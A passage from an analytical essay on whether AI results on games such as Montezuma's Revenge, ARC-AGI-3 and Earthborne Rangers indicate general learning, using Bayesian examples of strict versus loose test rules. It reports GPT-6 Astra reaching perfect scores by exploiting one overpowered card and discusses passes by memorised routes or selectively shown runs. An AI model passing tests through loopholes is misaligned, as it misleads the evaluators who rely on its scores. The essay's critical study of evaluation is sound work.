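| Tetris, one type of piece | 9.0 | 17.6 | 49.5 |
| Stacking blocks on a grid | 9.0 | 29.5 | 15.2 |
| Shopping on a simulated website | 7.0 | 19.1 | 13.4 |
| School mathematics | 89.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| Database queries | 25.0 | 17.5 | 19.8 |

Practice on either game improved the model's performance on the other and on planning tasks, including shopping, which is very different from pushing boxes. It didn't help with mathematics, though the model had little room to improve there, and the model got worse at database queries despite having plenty of room to improve. These results are consistent with games teaching planning over many steps and not much else. However, they come from only one small model, and the shopping gain may come partly from practice in interacting with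 software turn by turn.

### The uneven profile of 2026

In early 2026, the best models wrote good code and solved hard mathematics problems but did badly at the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 and AI GameStore. Anyone who had inferred from their mathematics results that these models could learn a simple new game would have been wrong. Inferring from a model's game results how well it would do at other tasks could fail in the same way.

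Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) tested learning more directly. Models played Earthborne Rangers, a complex board game, repeatedly and could take notes between games, but they showed little sign of improving with experience. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* explains that the game is obscure enough that models probably haven't memorised it, and that poor vision shouldn't decide the result because the game consists almost entirely of cards.

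The gap between games and other work then narrowed quickly. GPT-6 Astra nearly completed ARC-AGI-3 in September. In October, Epoch AI's Benjamin Ou and Simon Chen reported that leading models won the card game Slay the Spire over 90% of the time at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest. Some months earlier, leading models had barely been able to win it. Slay the Spire is a well-known game, so its results are better evidence of skill than of learning.

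AI improved more slowly at some other tasks than at games. The blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) made forecasts in January and scored them in August. It had given an 80% chance that by the end of the year an AI would play Pokémon, or a game as hard, at least as well as a typical ten-year-old. Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May, after about 112,000 steps spread over months, and a newer Claude model finished a remake in June in about 50 hours. AI progress in mathematics was far ahead of the forecasts. But no AI had come close to organising a wedding for 100 guests, though the blog had given a 20% chance that one would be able to.

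A system that can finish a 50-hour game may not be able to deal with wedding caterers for six months. Planning a wedding may require more reliability than a game, where the player can lose a battle and try again. The models' improvement at games is consistent with the deep world, since they also got better at nearly everything else, but it is equally consistent with the contingent world if developers trained them on games.

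### Passes by narrow means

GPT-6 Astra also got a perfect score in more than half of its attempts at Earthborne Rangers. Epoch AI says Astra did this by exploiting one overpowered card, which Epoch AI has now banned. Finding such cards is a kind of learning, and good human players look for them too. But this discovery is useful only in that game, and the perfect scores don't show whether Astra can manage the rest of the game.

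This happened in a test with an obscure game and a score designed to measure improvement, so a game's novelty alone doesn't prevent a system from passing with a narrow ability. A harness can also produce a narrow pass if it works in one game but fails in the next, as happened on ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder reports that Chollet thinks a truly general system shouldn't need task-specific human guidance if ordinary people can do the task without help.

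A narrow pass in Montezuma's Revenge could come from a memorised route, or from developers running thousands of attempts and showing only the best. A system that passed this way might learn a new spreadsheet program no faster than its predecessors.

### Failures for reasons other than learning

Vision caused many of the failures in *lmgame-Bench*. o4-mini scored 1.3 when it played Sokoban from screenshots, and 5.3 when the harness gave it the positions of the boxes and walls as text. The screenshot score alone therefore understates how well o4-mini can plan. A memory of earlier moves made no difference to its Sokoban score. Across all the games, 40% of the runs without a harness were no better than random play, compared with about 13% of the runs with one.

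Poor control can look like poor learning too. whybyfire built a simple platform game for OpenAI's Operator to play. Operator recognised the hazards and worked out how to use a badly explained grappling tool, but got stuck on a ladder. It climbed so slowly that it couldn't see itself moving, and it kept drifting off to the left. After whybyfire told it to keep pressing "up", it finished the game in 32 seconds.

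whybyfire concluded that Operator met the Montezuma requirement as originally intended. That goes too far, since the game was much simpler than Montezuma's Revenge and the decisive hint came from a person. But the trial does show why testers should find out where a system fails. A system that never works out what the key is for has a different problem from one that knows and keeps missing the jump.

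Testers can check why a system failed by changing one thing at a time. They can describe the screen in text, pause the game during each decision, or let the system choose a destination and have a script make the jumps. If the system then learns the game quickly, the original failure came from perception or control. These aids would break the rules of the Montezuma criterion, so testers should report the results alongside the official one, not in place of it.

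### The same pass under strict and loose rules

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis after new evidence. If G means that a system has general learning, then after a pass:

P(G | pass) = P(pass | G) × P(G) ÷ [P(pass | G) × P(G) + P(pass | not G) × P(not G)]

Suppose, for illustration, that an observer thinks a new system has a 20% chance of being capable of general learning. Under strict rules, the game is new, the system sees only the screen, and every attempt counts. Under loose rules, the game is famous, any earlier training is allowed, and one good run is enough to pass.

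| | Strict rules | Loose rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of a pass with general learning | 60% | 90% |
| Chance of a pass without it | 3% | 60% |
| Probability of general learning after a pass | 83% | 27% |
| Probability of general learning after a failure | 9% | 6% |

For the strict pass, the calculation is 0.6 × 0.2 ÷ (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.03 × 0.8), or 0.12 ÷ 0.144. For the loose pass, it is 0.18 ÷ 0.66. The strict pass therefore raises the observer's estimate from 20% to 83%, while the loose pass raises it only to 27%, even though videos of the two successful runs might look identical. The estimates differ mainly because systems without general learning would pass the loose test much more often.

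Failing the loose test, however, is slightly stronger evidence that a system is not a general learner than failing a stricter one, because nearly every general learner would pass the loose test.

Now suppose that slow vision reduces a general learner's chance of passing under the strict rules from 60% to 10%. A failure then lowers the estimate only from 20% to about 19%. Even if strict rules make a pass convincing, a failure can be almost no evidence about general learning when the rules also test eyesight and reflexes.

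The Montezuma criterion mixes the two sets of rules, being strict about what the system sees and loose about earlier training.

### Criteria that nobody tries to meet

A forecaster may also find that a test has no result at all. Laboratories publish mathematics and coding scores with every new model because customers care about them. Hardly anyone buys a model to play a video game from 1984, so laboratories have less reason to publish a score for it.

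A forecasting question with several requirements resolves only when someone has demonstrated all of them. Suppose a model can already meet all four requirements for weakly general AI, and all but the game requirement are well documented. If there is a 25% chance each year (an invented figure) that someone tests the model properly on the game and publishes the evidence, the question will stay open for four years on average. During that time, its forecast date depends on people's interest in running that test rather than on what AI can do.

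A lack of reported successes is stronger evidence that AI can't do a task when people have a good reason to try. Planned Obsolescence applies this reasoning to two of its forecasts. It considers the wedding clearly out of reach because there is money in it and someone would have announced a success. It considers a child's birthday party for about 20 guests unclear, since an AI could perhaps organise one if somebody put enough work into the software and paid for enough computation.

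As with the birthday party, the question about Montezuma's Revenge may once have stayed open because few people were interested in testing it. That has changed somewhat since Krug published a video of Astra playing the game and the Portal run showed that a single enthusiast can do such an experiment. If the question stays open now, lack of interest explains it less well, though a video is still far easier to make than a complete record. A sponsor could remove the doubt by testing every new flagship model on the game and publishing the failures as well as the successes.

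Critics of the Metaculus question about weakly general AI say its forecasts are only about its detailed criteria, not about weakly general AI. A system could do most office work but fail a criterion about visual inputs, or meet every criterion and still be unable to learn a new job. The usual reply is that a forecast needs exact criteria to be checkable. Even whybyfire, one of the critics, agrees that criteria must be precise for a question to resolve fairly.

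The blog Planned Obsolescence has an example of what happens otherwise. One of its forecasts was about an AI writing a paper that a top mathematics journal could publish. When AI systems began proving open conjectures, the blog at first counted the forecast as fulfilled. After readers objected that the systems couldn't have written up the results well enough, the blog changed its verdict to ambiguous, and either side of a bet on the forecast would have had a case.

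The reply justifies having exact criteria but not these particular ones, and exactness has a drawback. Planned Obsolescence notes that its milestones were chosen partly because they were easy to specify, and that such tasks are also easier for AI. The Montezuma criterion may therefore be met too early, because games suit machines unusually well, or confirmed too late, because nobody bothers to document a pass. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so a forecaster can't correct the date by simply adding or subtracting a year.

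Metaculus could keep the existing question's exact wording and add a second question about whether a system that meets the Montezuma criterion will also learn an unfamiliar accounting program within 20 hours. The answer would provide some evidence about generality, which is only assumed in the existing question.

### One game or a random sample

Using many games reduces the influence of any one game's peculiarities. Suppose each game correlates at 0.35 with general learning ability, and any two games correlate at 0.30 with each other. The average score on k games then correlates with that ability at:

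0.35 × √(k ÷ (1 + 0.30 × (k − 1)))

In an invented example with figures typical of studies of people, one game gives a correlation of 0.35, ten give 0.58 and a hundred give 0.63, so the first ten games bring most of the increase. The evidence from actual studies is less clear. Bipp and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.38 when researchers used several game measures and 0.29 when they used one, but the difference disappeared after accounting for other features of the studies.

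Using a sample of games also helps against narrow passes, provided that the games have different loopholes. In the example with loose rules, a general learner is 1.5 times as likely to pass as another system. If a system passes ten such games and the results are otherwise independent, the odds that it is a general learner are multiplied by 1.5 ten times, or by about 58, which raises the estimate from 20% to 94%. But if one loophole works for all ten games, such as a library of walkthroughs in the training data, the nine passes after the first add no evidence, and the estimate stays at the 27% reached after one pass.

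Choosing the games at random, rather than by hand, lets testers estimate how much of a larger collection a system can learn. If a system learns 90 of 100 games drawn at random from a defined collection, it can probably learn between 84% and 96% of the whole collection. A pass on Montezuma's Revenge doesn't support such an estimate, because the game is famous among researchers for being hard in one particular way. If the testers announce the draw in advance, a laboratory also can't report only the games that went well.

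Even a large sample of games can only show that a system learns games in general, because it includes no tasks such as dealing with a caterer or using an accounting program. To test whether learning games quickly predicts learning other tasks quickly, researchers could take models released within a few months of each other and measure how fast each learns ten new games and ten new tasks of other kinds, with the same limit on practice. If the models that learn the games fastest also learn the other tasks fastest, a game is a reasonable stand-in for those tasks. If the two rankings are unrelated, even a perfect record on games would be little evidence of how fast a system learns anything else.
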